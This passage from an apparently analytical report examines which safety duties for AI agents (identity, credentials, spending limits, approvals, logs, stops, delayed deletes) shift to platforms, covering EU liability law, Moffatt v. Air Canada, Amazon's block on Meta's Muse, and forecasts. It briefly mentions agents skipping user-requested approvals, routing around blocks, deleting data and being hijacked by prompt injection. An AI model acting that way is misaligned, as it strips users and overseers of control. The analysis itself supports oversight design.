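| National law complete | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps taken | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

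Germany, one of the 12, published its act on 27 October 2026, and it applies from 9 December. A week after publication, Eversheds Sutherland still listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with Lithuania among the countries that had only started. Reed Smith's count is more convincing because it gives the number of Lithuania's act and the date parliament adopted it. But Eversheds Sutherland is probably right that many countries will miss the deadline.

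In a country that misses the directive's deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't apply the directive directly to a private company. A user in Spain whose agent deletes her photos on 10 December may therefore have a weaker claim than a user in Germany with the same loss.

National rules can also differ once they are in place. Finland and Sweden proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, which would make the presumptions easier for claimants to use. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

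The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, and the government will not decide whether to legislate until after the report.

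### A chatbot's promise: Moffatt v. Air Canada

People who lose only money usually have to rely on other areas of law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information.

Jake Moffatt was arranging travel after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the page it linked to said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused the refund.

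Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

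The decision supports the sensible principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers, even when it does so through software. But it is weak authority for other cases. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. The chatbot only gave information and did not book or pay for anything. No software supplier was a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether a platform should share the loss.

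It also matters whose software made the mistake. Moffatt was an outsider who relied on the airline's software. In the wrong-Cambridge case, the traveller's employer deployed the agent and the hotel did nothing wrong. If anything, *Moffatt* suggests that the employer shouldn't expect the hotel to pay for the agent's mistake.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States, and rules in China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under the framework, these organisations remain accountable for their agents' behaviour. They should limit an agent's tools and data before it starts work, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training they need.

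Singapore's framework gives platforms and model suppliers less responsibility than deployers. It advises deployers to set out their suppliers' obligations in contracts, so a platform's duties depend partly on its customers' bargaining power. The framework is voluntary and creates no new liability, but the country's existing laws still apply.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on the technical problem of identifying and authorising software agents, including AI agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how organisations could use existing standards to identify agents, limit their authority and link their actions to the people they act for. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password.

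Much of this work would fall to the platforms that issue and check credentials, while deployers would still have to decide what each agent may do. The paper invited comments and binds neither group. It could still have practical effects, because customers often write NIST's standards into their contracts, and a platform that ignored those standards might lose business.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, binding since August 2023, make companies that offer it to the public responsible for the content it generates. The measures also cover companies that provide generative AI through an API, so a platform that sells access to a model can have duties of its own. They don't apply to a company that uses generative AI only internally.

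In May 2026, China's cyberspace administration issued a document that Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) describes as rules for intelligent agents. That description doesn't establish whether the document binds companies, because Chinese regulators issue both measures, which can impose duties and penalties on companies, and policy opinions, which mainly direct ministries and local governments. Either way, the 2023 measures still apply to an agent that generates text or images for the Chinese public.

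### Can a contract move liability?

Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract can't exclude or limit what a company owes the injured person. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. Contracts between the companies therefore affect how they reimburse each other, much as the card networks' rules move fraud losses between banks and merchants.

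Suppose a defect in a model makes a private user's agent delete her photos, and restoring them costs €3,000. The model provider has agreed by contract to cover such losses for the application's maker up to €1,000. The user can claim the full €3,000 from the application's maker, which would recover €1,000 under the contract and bear the other €2,000. If the model provider were bankrupt, the application's maker might bear the whole loss. The user could also claim the €3,000 directly from the model provider, which made the defective component. The cap wouldn't limit her claim because she never agreed to it.

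The companies can even agree to waive reimbursement entirely. The directive specifically upholds such a waiver when the defective component came from a small software company. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and that Germany considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allowed these waivers. A large application maker might accept a waiver to get a useful component from a start-up that could not afford to reimburse it.

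Contracts have a little more effect under the AI Act. If a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, the two can agree to divide the provider's obligations differently. But an employer that pays a consultant to supervise its hiring agent generally remains the deployer, and a regulator can still hold the employer to the deployer's duties.

Contracts matter most for the losses that these laws leave out. A hosting company and a business customer can often agree to cap the compensation for a deleted database. Consumers have more protection, because EU law makes unfair terms in their contracts unenforceable.

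No such agreement binds the guest whose passport details an agent sent to the wrong hotel. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, he can claim compensation from a company that decided how to use his data. He can also claim from a company that processed the data on the first company's behalf, such as a platform, but only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or ignored the first company's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, he can recover the whole amount from either one, and the companies must settle their shares between themselves.

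## What can go wrong when platforms take over safety?

Railway's new delay on deletions protected all its customers at once, but a bug in it would have affected them all just as quickly. Platform operators can also use safety as a reason to shut out competitors, and customers may end up relying on controls that they can't inspect or take to another platform.

### One fault in every application

Suppose 100 travel applications each run their own check on payments, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, 100 × 0.01 = 1 application fails per year. Now suppose all 100 use a single check that a platform runs, also with a 1% chance of a serious fault. The average is still one, because a 1% chance of 100 failures also works out at one a year. But the failures arrive very differently:

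| In a given year | Separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications that fail | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that six or more fail | About 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

In most years the shared check looks better. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without a fault, so even a long clean record doesn't show that the risk is small.

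Whether the bunching matters depends on how harm grows with the number of applications that fail. If one travel application fails, its customers can use another, and hotels can sort out a few bad bookings by phone. If all 100 fail on the same morning, customers can't switch and hotels have too many bad bookings to handle that way. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of applications that fail in a year. The separate checks then cause about 2 units of harm a year on average, and the shared check causes 100. To do as well as the separate checks, the shared one would need a fault rate of about 0.02%, which is 50 times lower than theirs. If harm grows only in proportion to the number of failures, the shared check is better as long as its fault rate is at all lower than theirs.

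A platform with a specialist security team might be far more reliable than 100 small companies. The companies' checks are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on three families of models, so many applications already share some weaknesses.

#### The CrowdStrike update

In a well-documented failure of this kind, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for attacks. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

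Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But large organisations were especially likely to use Falcon, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

Part of Falcon ran in the Windows kernel, where attackers find it hard to switch off. Zou and colleagues want to put checks on agents in the Linux kernel for much the same reason. They use eBPF, a technology that examines each program before loading it. This should prevent most crashes like this one, but it wouldn't stop a platform from sending every customer a rule that wrongly blocks all payments.

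If a platform's action classifier goes offline, the platform can make agents wait or let them continue unchecked. Waiting is usually safer before a payment, but it could be harmful if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. Customers quickly notice when their agents stop, but a classifier that started approving every action might go unnoticed for weeks.

Applications that depend on the same platform can all be disrupted at once, even when nothing is broken. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, but until then any application built on those models needed a substitute.

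Platforms can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike began to do after the outage. If one of the 100 travel applications gets the update first and the fault shows up there, the other 99 keep the old version. But a staged release also delays urgent security fixes.

Applications can also keep a simple check of their own, such as a €300 limit on hotel payments. If the shared check failed, about 99 of the 100 applications would still have a working limit, assuming the same 1% fault rate as before. This helps only if the two checks are independent. If both get the user's spending limit from the same platform, an error in that number could make both fail.

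### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel and send email, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

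The two companies' positions look like this:

| Issue | Amazon's claim | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing | No public answer when the block began |
| Credentials | Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials | Credentials go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them |
| Consent | Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store, and a shop may refuse | Users choose what Muse connects to, and Muse asks them before a purchase |

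Meta's side of the table comes from its launch announcement, Meta (2026), which predates the block.

Both companies could be right about credentials. Meta holds the passwords and the model can't read them, which should stop a malicious web page from tricking Muse into revealing one, but doesn't rule out a break-in at Meta's storage. Meta also said that later in 2026 it would introduce a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta has no access. That suggests Meta could technically access the data in the current version.

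Meta relies on the customer's consent for Muse to act, while Amazon wants the shop's consent too. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. Amazon made the same comparison in its earlier dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. The comparison fits only partly, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food to the public, whereas Muse acts for someone who already has an Amazon account.

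Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves. If an agent looks exactly like its user, nobody can later work out which of them placed a disputed order. But its required method is weak. Amazon's terms require agents to include a piece of identifying text in their requests, and a dishonest agent can leave the text out or copy another agent's. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine likens the requirement to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. A signed credential would be harder to fake, but companies have not yet adopted a common one for agents.

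#### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops in customers' accounts. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but it never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August.

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains why the court lifted the injunction. Comet works through the user's own browser, which sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives navigation instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, and later accused Perplexity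 of misleading the judges.

The ruling may help Meta less than it helped Perplexity, because Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and its requests presumably reach Amazon from there rather than from the customer's device. Even Perplexity didn't win a right to access Amazon's store. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* notes that retailers can still sue under their terms of service, and advises them to improve their technical blocks on agents.

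#### Is it a safety rule or a business rule?

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its yearly revenue. An agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. Amazon also has its own shopping tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

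A commercial motive doesn't make the security objections false. Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

| Evidence | Suggests a safety restriction | Suggests protection of a business |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Amazon's own agents and partners | They must meet the same rules | They get exemptions |
| What ends the block | Fixing the security problems | Paying, or agreeing to show advertisements |
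| What the block covers | Risky actions, such as opening order histories | Everything, including searching for products |
| Amazon's records | More fraud or mistaken orders through agents | No difference from ordinary customers |

Some of this evidence already exists. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon says its own agent identifies itself on other companies' sites and lets brands opt out, which is consistent with what Amazon asks of Meta. But people familiar with the two companies' talks told Herrera that search results and advertising were major issues. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in November that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

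The requirement to identify an agent therefore looks like a reasonable safety rule, but the complete block looks at least partly commercial. The most useful additional evidence would be data on fraud and mistaken orders, which Amazon can't easily collect while agents look like people. This is another reason to require identification. But if Amazon blocks identified agents for commercial reasons, their makers have an incentive to disguise them, and the safety rule stops working.

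Other companies also restrict agents. The Journal's opinion article *Could an AI agent work for you* lists JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Delta Air Lines among companies that are blocking external agents. Banks have an obvious security argument, since a mistaken transfer could empty an account. Yelp, a review site, allows access only to agents in its paid data licensing programme, which is plainly a commercial condition.

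Developers can remove some of the legitimate objections. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise making agents identify themselves, show the user the shop's terms and log the user's acceptance. But they warn that a platform may still contest an agent's right to access it, even if the customer has authorised the agent.

### When customers can't leave

A company may depend on one platform to hold its agents' identities, rules and logs without being able to read the code that enforces those rules. Michael and Roesner, for example, discovered by trial and error that Claude sometimes skipped an approval the user had asked for. If the logs exist only in the platform's own format, the company may also struggle to investigate an old incident after it leaves the platform.

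Switching platforms creates its own risks. A company must issue new identities and rewrite its rules for different software, and a rule that is slightly too broad can block legitimate work. The company might stay with a weaker platform because switching seems dangerous.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks personal agents will make this sort of dependence common. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that people can switch between language models fairly easily, but an agent that knows someone's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace. Large companies can also promote their agents through products people already use. Google bundles Gemini with Android and Search, Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. Von Thun fears that one or a few companies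 could end up between buyers and sellers, charging high commissions and steering customers in ways they can't detect.

His proposals include stopping large companies from favouring their own agents, making services interoperable so people can switch, banning invasive surveillance, and requiring agents to serve their users' interests. The Open Markets Institute's earlier report, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, also calls for audits and for a duty of loyalty like the one a human agent owes a client.

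This is a forecast, and von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning. He argues for acting now because regulators waited too long with search and social media. The case for easy switching seems strong even without a monopoly, since customers who can't leave have little power to demand better safety controls.

*Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, a report on EU competition rules, distinguishes two risks. In the near term, established platforms may keep outside agents from growing. Later, a successful agent could become a gatekeeper itself and steer what people buy. Amazon's block on Meta's agent, Muse, is an example of the first risk, but forcing Amazon to admit Muse could bring the second closer. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Meta already has shopping deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy.

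### What the EU has ordered

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that rivals had lacked access to voice activation and to the permissions an assistant needs to act in other apps, while Google's Gemini had both. A second decision requires Google to share search data with competitors, including some AI services.

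Google has 12 months from the July decision to open Android, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google ricorre contro l'UE*. In these two decisions, the Commission only defined what compliance means and did not accuse Google of breaking the law. Google has appealed both and asked the court for interim relief.

Google objects that giving outside apps deep access to the system bypasses hardware protections and risks a "security catastrophe" (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The danger is real, because an assistant that can act in other apps could do a lot of harm after a prompt injection. But Gemini is also a language model with that access, so it carries the same risk. Google could answer the suspicion of self-interest by publishing a security test and applying it to both Gemini and its rivals.

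The Commission has also used ordinary competition law against Meta, the company that Amazon shut out in September. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates further, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026).

Neither action would settle a dispute like the one over Muse. The DMA duty behind the Android decision covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not online stores. The new Commission guidelines are more relevant. A dominant company may be abusing its position under them if it restricts access to something it developed for outsiders to use, such as an API, even when rivals could manage without it. If Amazon were dominant in a European market and opened an API to some shopping agents, it might find it harder to justify refusing others.

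ICLE, a research centre critical of the DMA, argues that the EU wrote the law for an earlier kind of technology and should rethink its whole structure. The gap for online stores shows that its concern about fit is reasonable. The process is also slow. Muse reached its 10 million users in less than two months, but the changes in the Android case are due 18 months after the Commission opened it in January 2026, and the appeal could delay them further.

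### What the remedies leave unsolved

Handing every control back to customers would make many of them less safe. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Meta built Muse for people with no technical experience. A separate agent, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, so customers who couldn't configure a firewall get something similar. They still have to trust Meta that Sentinel works, because Meta supplies both agents.

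Open protocols would reduce dependence on any one supplier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, already gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, as Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* describes. A common identity protocol would let a shop recognise agents from many makers without building a separate connection for each, though the shop could still refuse them. *Agentic AI* (Suarez and Berger, 2025) adds that patents or licences on a standard could restrict competition. A flaw in a protocol that everyone uses would also create a new way for many systems to fail together.

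A more ambitious proposal is to give people agents that no platform controls. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for public access to computing power and capable models, open standards, and market regulation. Users would then be less exposed to a platform's commercial interests, but someone would still have to secure the agents. Pirch and colleagues found serious weaknesses in all four open-source agents they examined.

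Portable records would let a customer take logs, permissions and rules to a new supplier, which would help with investigations and make it easier to switch. But a log that records "approved" is of limited use if the new supplier can't tell which version of the old classifier approved the action, or why. Logs of an agent's work also contain other people's emails and bookings, so each transfer creates another privacy risk. And even if a customer can move its rules, it may not be able to move the software that enforced them.

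Outside auditors can inspect what customers can't. The European Commission's decision on Google's search data requires independent audits as one of its privacy safeguards, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*. An auditor could similarly test whether a platform's hosted control on agents blocks what the platform claims and whether the platform's own agents face the same rules. But the results would apply only to the version tested, and the platform can change its classifier the following week. A customer with no alternative platform can also do little about a bad report.

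## Which duties are likely to move next, and which will stay with applications?

Some platforms already issue agents' identities, hold their credentials, review their actions and delay their deletions. Four questions help to predict which other duties will follow:

1. Do many products need the same control?
2. Can the platform enforce it, leaving the agent no way around it?
3. Does the platform know enough to judge the action?
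4. Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The question about enforcement matters because agents often find another route when something blocks them. The questions about knowledge and cost come from older work on computer networks and accident law.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses which jobs a network should do for the applications that use it. It argues that the network can't do a job alone if doing it completely and correctly requires the application's knowledge. At best, the network can do part of the job and save the application some work.

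Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check the data in transit, but a disk might misread the file before it leaves, or the receiving computer might save it wrongly. A careful program therefore compares the finished copy with the original, using a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents), and tries again if they differ. Since the program has to do this anyway, a very reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

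Programmers at MIT assumed that their network was reliable because it checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

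An application maker could make the same mistake with an agent platform. If the maker assumes that a payment network has "checked the booking", it might be that nobody checks which Cambridge the meeting is in.

Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and it is weaker for agents in two ways. First, a program can resend a damaged file, but nobody can take back an itinerary that a stranger has read, so a check before the action is more valuable than one that only saves a retry. Second, the argument assumes that the application is well-behaved. Saltzer and colleagues accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking data, even if well-behaved programs already encrypt their own. A permission check outside the agent has a similar purpose. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system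 design"*, adds trust as a criterion for where a function belongs, which matters when the platform sells a rival product.

### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the loss fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply.

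Suppose accidental deletions by AI agents cost a hosting company's customers €900,000 a year. The hosting company could prevent nearly all of them by spending €100,000 on delaying deletions. The makers of the agents could achieve the same for €300,000, and the customers for €500,000 in extra backups. The hosting company is the least-cost avoider, and if it has to pay for the losses, it will presumably add the delay.

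If the customers bear the losses instead, they could still pay the hosting company €100,000 to add the delay, which is cheaper than making their own backups. But thousands of customers would have to organise this, and each would prefer the others to pay.

The party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost also needs enough information to act. In a later article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi therefore asked who was best placed to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and then act on that comparison. A hosting company can easily add a delay, but a customer knows better whether a particular database is worth protecting for a week. And when two companies' checks are both worthwhile, as in the earlier example of a travel application and an agent platform, making one company bear the whole loss gives the other no reason to add its check.

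### When is a shared control cheaper?

Suppose 200 products need a control that would cost each of them 50 units to build. A platform could build one version for 2,000 units, plus 5 units to connect each product.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each product builds its own | 200 × 50 | 10,000 |
| The platform builds one that fits every product | 2,000 + (200 × 5) | 3,000 |
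| The platform builds one that fits badly | 2,000 + (200 × 5) + (200 × 40) | 11,000 |

The last row adds a misfit cost of 40 units per product, which is what a product loses when a general rule doesn't suit it. For example, a travel application loses bookings when a shared check blocks legitimate payments. Adding the misfit cost turns a saving of 7,000 units into a loss of 1,000.

The platform's version is cheaper when:

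(fixed cost ÷ number of products) + connection cost + misfit cost < cost of building your own

With 200 products, the fixed cost comes to 10 units each, so the platform is cheaper if the misfit cost is below 35. With no misfit, the platform needs at least 45 products to be cheaper, and with a misfit cost of 40 it needs more than 400. If the misfit cost reaches 45, the platform isn't cheaper with any number of products.

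When the misfit cost varies between products, it can be cheaper for only some of them to use the shared control. Suppose it suits 150 of the products perfectly but costs the other 50 products 160 units each. The average is still 40. If those 50 build their own controls and the rest use the platform's, the total is 2,000 + (150 × 5) + (50 × 50) = 5,250. This is much less than the 10,000 if every product builds its own or the 11,000 if they all use the platform's. Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who wanted applications to be able to replace any function that the operating system supplied.

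Opting out of a control is riskier when the control protects other people. An application maker that finds an email check inconvenient may not care much about the strangers who receive its agent's mistaken emails. In that case, the platform could ask for evidence that the replacement check works. The calculation also assumes that all the controls are equally effective and leaves out the risk of many products failing together.

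### Nine duties

The four questions give different answers for different duties:

| Duty | Do many products need the same control? | Can a platform enforce it? | Does the platform know enough? | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Yes | Yes, where services require its credentials | Yes | Identity system |
| Credential storage | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no other copy | Yes | Credential provider |
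| Spending limits | Yes | Yes, when the agent pays | It knows the amount, but not the right limit | Card issuer, using the customer's limit |
| Approval rules | Partly | Yes, for actions that pass through it | Only for clearly dangerous actions | Platform for general rules, deployer for the rest |
| Activity logs | Yes | Only for actions that pass through it | It knows what happened, but often not why | Platform to record, deployer to review |
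| Emergency stops | Yes | Yes, for agents that it runs | It can stop an agent, but may not know when that is safe | Agent runtime |
| Delayed deletes | Yes | Yes, for data that it stores | Not how long the customer needs | Storage provider |
| Refunds | Partly | Only the payment | Not whether the purchase was a mistake | Merchant and application |
| Judging a task's purpose | No | No | No | Application, with the user's help |

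Agent identity and credential storage are the easiest duties to move to platforms. A payroll agent and a travel-booking agent both need their credentials protected from theft, and a platform can protect them the same way whatever each agent is for. The deployer still has to decide which agents should exist and who owns them.

Responsibility for spending limits will probably be split. A card issuer can refuse a payment wherever the agent runs, and it can keep a running total across several agents that use the same card, which no single application can do. But only the traveller and her employer know whether €300 is a sensible limit for this trip.

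Approval rules are harder to divide. Automated checks recognise destructive commands much better than they interpret vague requests, so general prohibitions can move to the platform, while rules about a company's own clients and colleagues stay with the deployer. Demand for better tools is strong. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third among AI security priorities. Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from this demand, including one that sells tools for overseeing agents. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers checked the paper.

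Activity logs have to come from several places. When an agent books a hotel, the runtime can record the tool call, the hotel can record the reservation, and the application can record that the traveller asked for "somewhere quiet". Platforms can use a common format and link these records, but someone who understands the trip still has to read them.

Only the timing of an emergency stop depends on the task. An agent comparing hotels can stop at any moment, unlike one halfway through moving a hospital's records. The platform can supply the stop command, but the application maker has to define when stopping is safe.

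Delayed deletes are likely to spread because storage companies can add them without changing any agent, though customers still have to choose the length of the delay.

Refunds are likely to move more slowly. A payment network can return money, but it can't easily tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. If it refunded every booking that a customer blamed on an agent, hotels would lose money and customers would have less reason to check what their agents book. Networks could instead standardise the evidence and deadlines for disputes and leave hotels' cancellation terms in place.

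Judging a task's purpose fails the test most clearly. Even the application may not have enough information to tell which Cambridge the traveller meant. Saltzer and colleagues warned designers to identify a system's real ends carefully, and here one end is a person. The easiest precaution is probably for the application to ask "England or Massachusetts?" before it pays. A platform could require a question before every large payment, but it would lack the information to choose the right question.

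### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities below are the author's judgement as of late November 2026. Each forecast covers the period to 31 December 2027, and public documents or a simple test should show whether it came true.

| Forecast | Probability (author's judgement) | Result that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google each give a new agent on their main managed agent service its own identity by default | 75% | On any of the three, a new agent runs by default under a person's account or one that several agents share |
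| OpenAI's Codex has automated review of risky actions on by default for new individual users | 70% | The review is still optional, or OpenAI has removed it |
| A card issuer with at least 10 million customers lets them set one running total for agents from two or more companies | 50% | No such issuer describes this feature in its terms or help pages |
| Amazon RDS, Azure SQL Database and Google Cloud SQL all keep a deleted database recoverable for at least 24 hours by default, even if a program deletes it with one command | 45% | A test deletion on any of these database services destroys the data sooner |
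| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft still don't promise in their standard terms to compensate business customers when an agent stays within its permissions but makes a poor choice | 90% | Any of the four publishes such a promise |

Confidence in the identity forecast is fairly high because Microsoft and Amazon already sell the necessary systems. It is limited because all three companies would have to change their defaults, and long-standing customers may resist. The Codex forecast is based on competitive pressure, since Anthropic has already made automated review the default in Claude Code and users dislike constant prompts.

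Keeping a running total of agents' spending is technically simple for an issuer, but recognising which payments come from agents is hard without a common credential. The deletion forecast is below 50% mainly because all three services must meet the condition, but also because some hosting companies' customers want data destroyed immediately.

The forecast about compensation has the highest probability because a promise to pay for poor choices would be expensive and easy to abuse. The supplier would have to decide whether a hotel was a bad choice, which is what a platform is least able to judge. An insurer might sell this protection separately, which would not count against the forecast.

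### Forecasts to the end of 2030

These forecasts run to 31 December 2030. They are less certain, and most depend on several companies or governments agreeing.

| Forecast | Probability (author's judgement) | Result that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the ten largest American online retailers accept the same kind of signed credential from agents made by three competing companies | 65% | Fewer than three do |
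| Visa or Mastercard has a dispute category for purchases in which an authorised agent misunderstood the cardholder | 60% | Neither network's published rules contain one |
| One published standard lets a single command stop an agent and its sub-agents on platforms run by two different companies | 40% | No two companies offer compatible versions |
| A law in force in the EU, the UK or the United States (at federal level) gives operators of agent platforms their own category of safety duties | 40% | None of the three has such a law in force |
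| At least three of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic still make business customers responsible for deciding whether an agent suits a particular task | 85% | Two or more of them accept that responsibility in their standard terms |

Even retailers that dislike outside agents have a reason to accept a common credential, because it helps them recognise the agents they want to block. A few large retailers might still refuse all outside agents and keep customers using the retailers' own agents.

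A dispute category would specify what evidence banks and merchants should collect, though it would not guarantee a refund. The networks have rewritten their rules before when a new technology changed who could prevent fraud. The stop command is less likely because companies gain less from it in ordinary use, but a serious incident involving agents on several platforms could quickly make it more likely.

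The legal forecast allows for slow legislation and for governments that prefer to extend existing categories. The EU has already delayed some of its AI rules, and the US federal government's latest agreement with AI companies is voluntary.

If one forecast made at 60% turned out wrong, that would be little evidence against the four-part test. But if a major supplier began to accept responsibility for judging customers' tasks, the test would need revision, because it would have failed on the duty where its result is clearest.

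### Three other paths

#### Models take over work from the harness

Better models may need less help from the software around them. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model and its harness from code that agents write for themselves while they work, including tests and temporary tools. An agent that writes good tests for its own work may need less checking by the application.

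This could move a lot of quality control to the model provider, but it is a poor reason to remove permission boundaries, because text that misleads the model could also mislead a check by the same model. Models already resist most attacks, but some still succeed. Trajectory Labs found a 0.09% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's models without permission checks. At that rate, one attack a year on each of the 50 million agents registered with Microsoft would mean 45,000 successes. This is only an illustration, since success rates will differ for real attacks and other companies' models.

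A better model might also generate more sensible questions, but it still has no access to a preference the user has never expressed. Fu and colleagues make the related point that human intent isn't itself code, even though software can estimate it or act on it.

#### Agents run on people's own computers

An agent that someone installs at home may never use a company's managed runtime. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards systems like OpenClaw, where an agent has a lasting workspace with its own files, browser, logs and permissions. The owner can change those permissions, and a careless or malicious owner can remove the limits they set.

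Local agents weaken any forecast that relies on the runtime. A cloud company's emergency stop is useless if the agent and its model run on someone's laptop. Tool providers keep their control, however. A card issuer can still refuse a payment, and a storage provider can still delay a deletion. If local agents become common, more safety work will probably move to tool providers, and owners will have to do more of the rest themselves.

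Shops and banks may also become stricter with agents they don't recognise. That would protect accounts, but it could make a home-made agent much less useful than one from a large company.

#### Large deployers build their own controls

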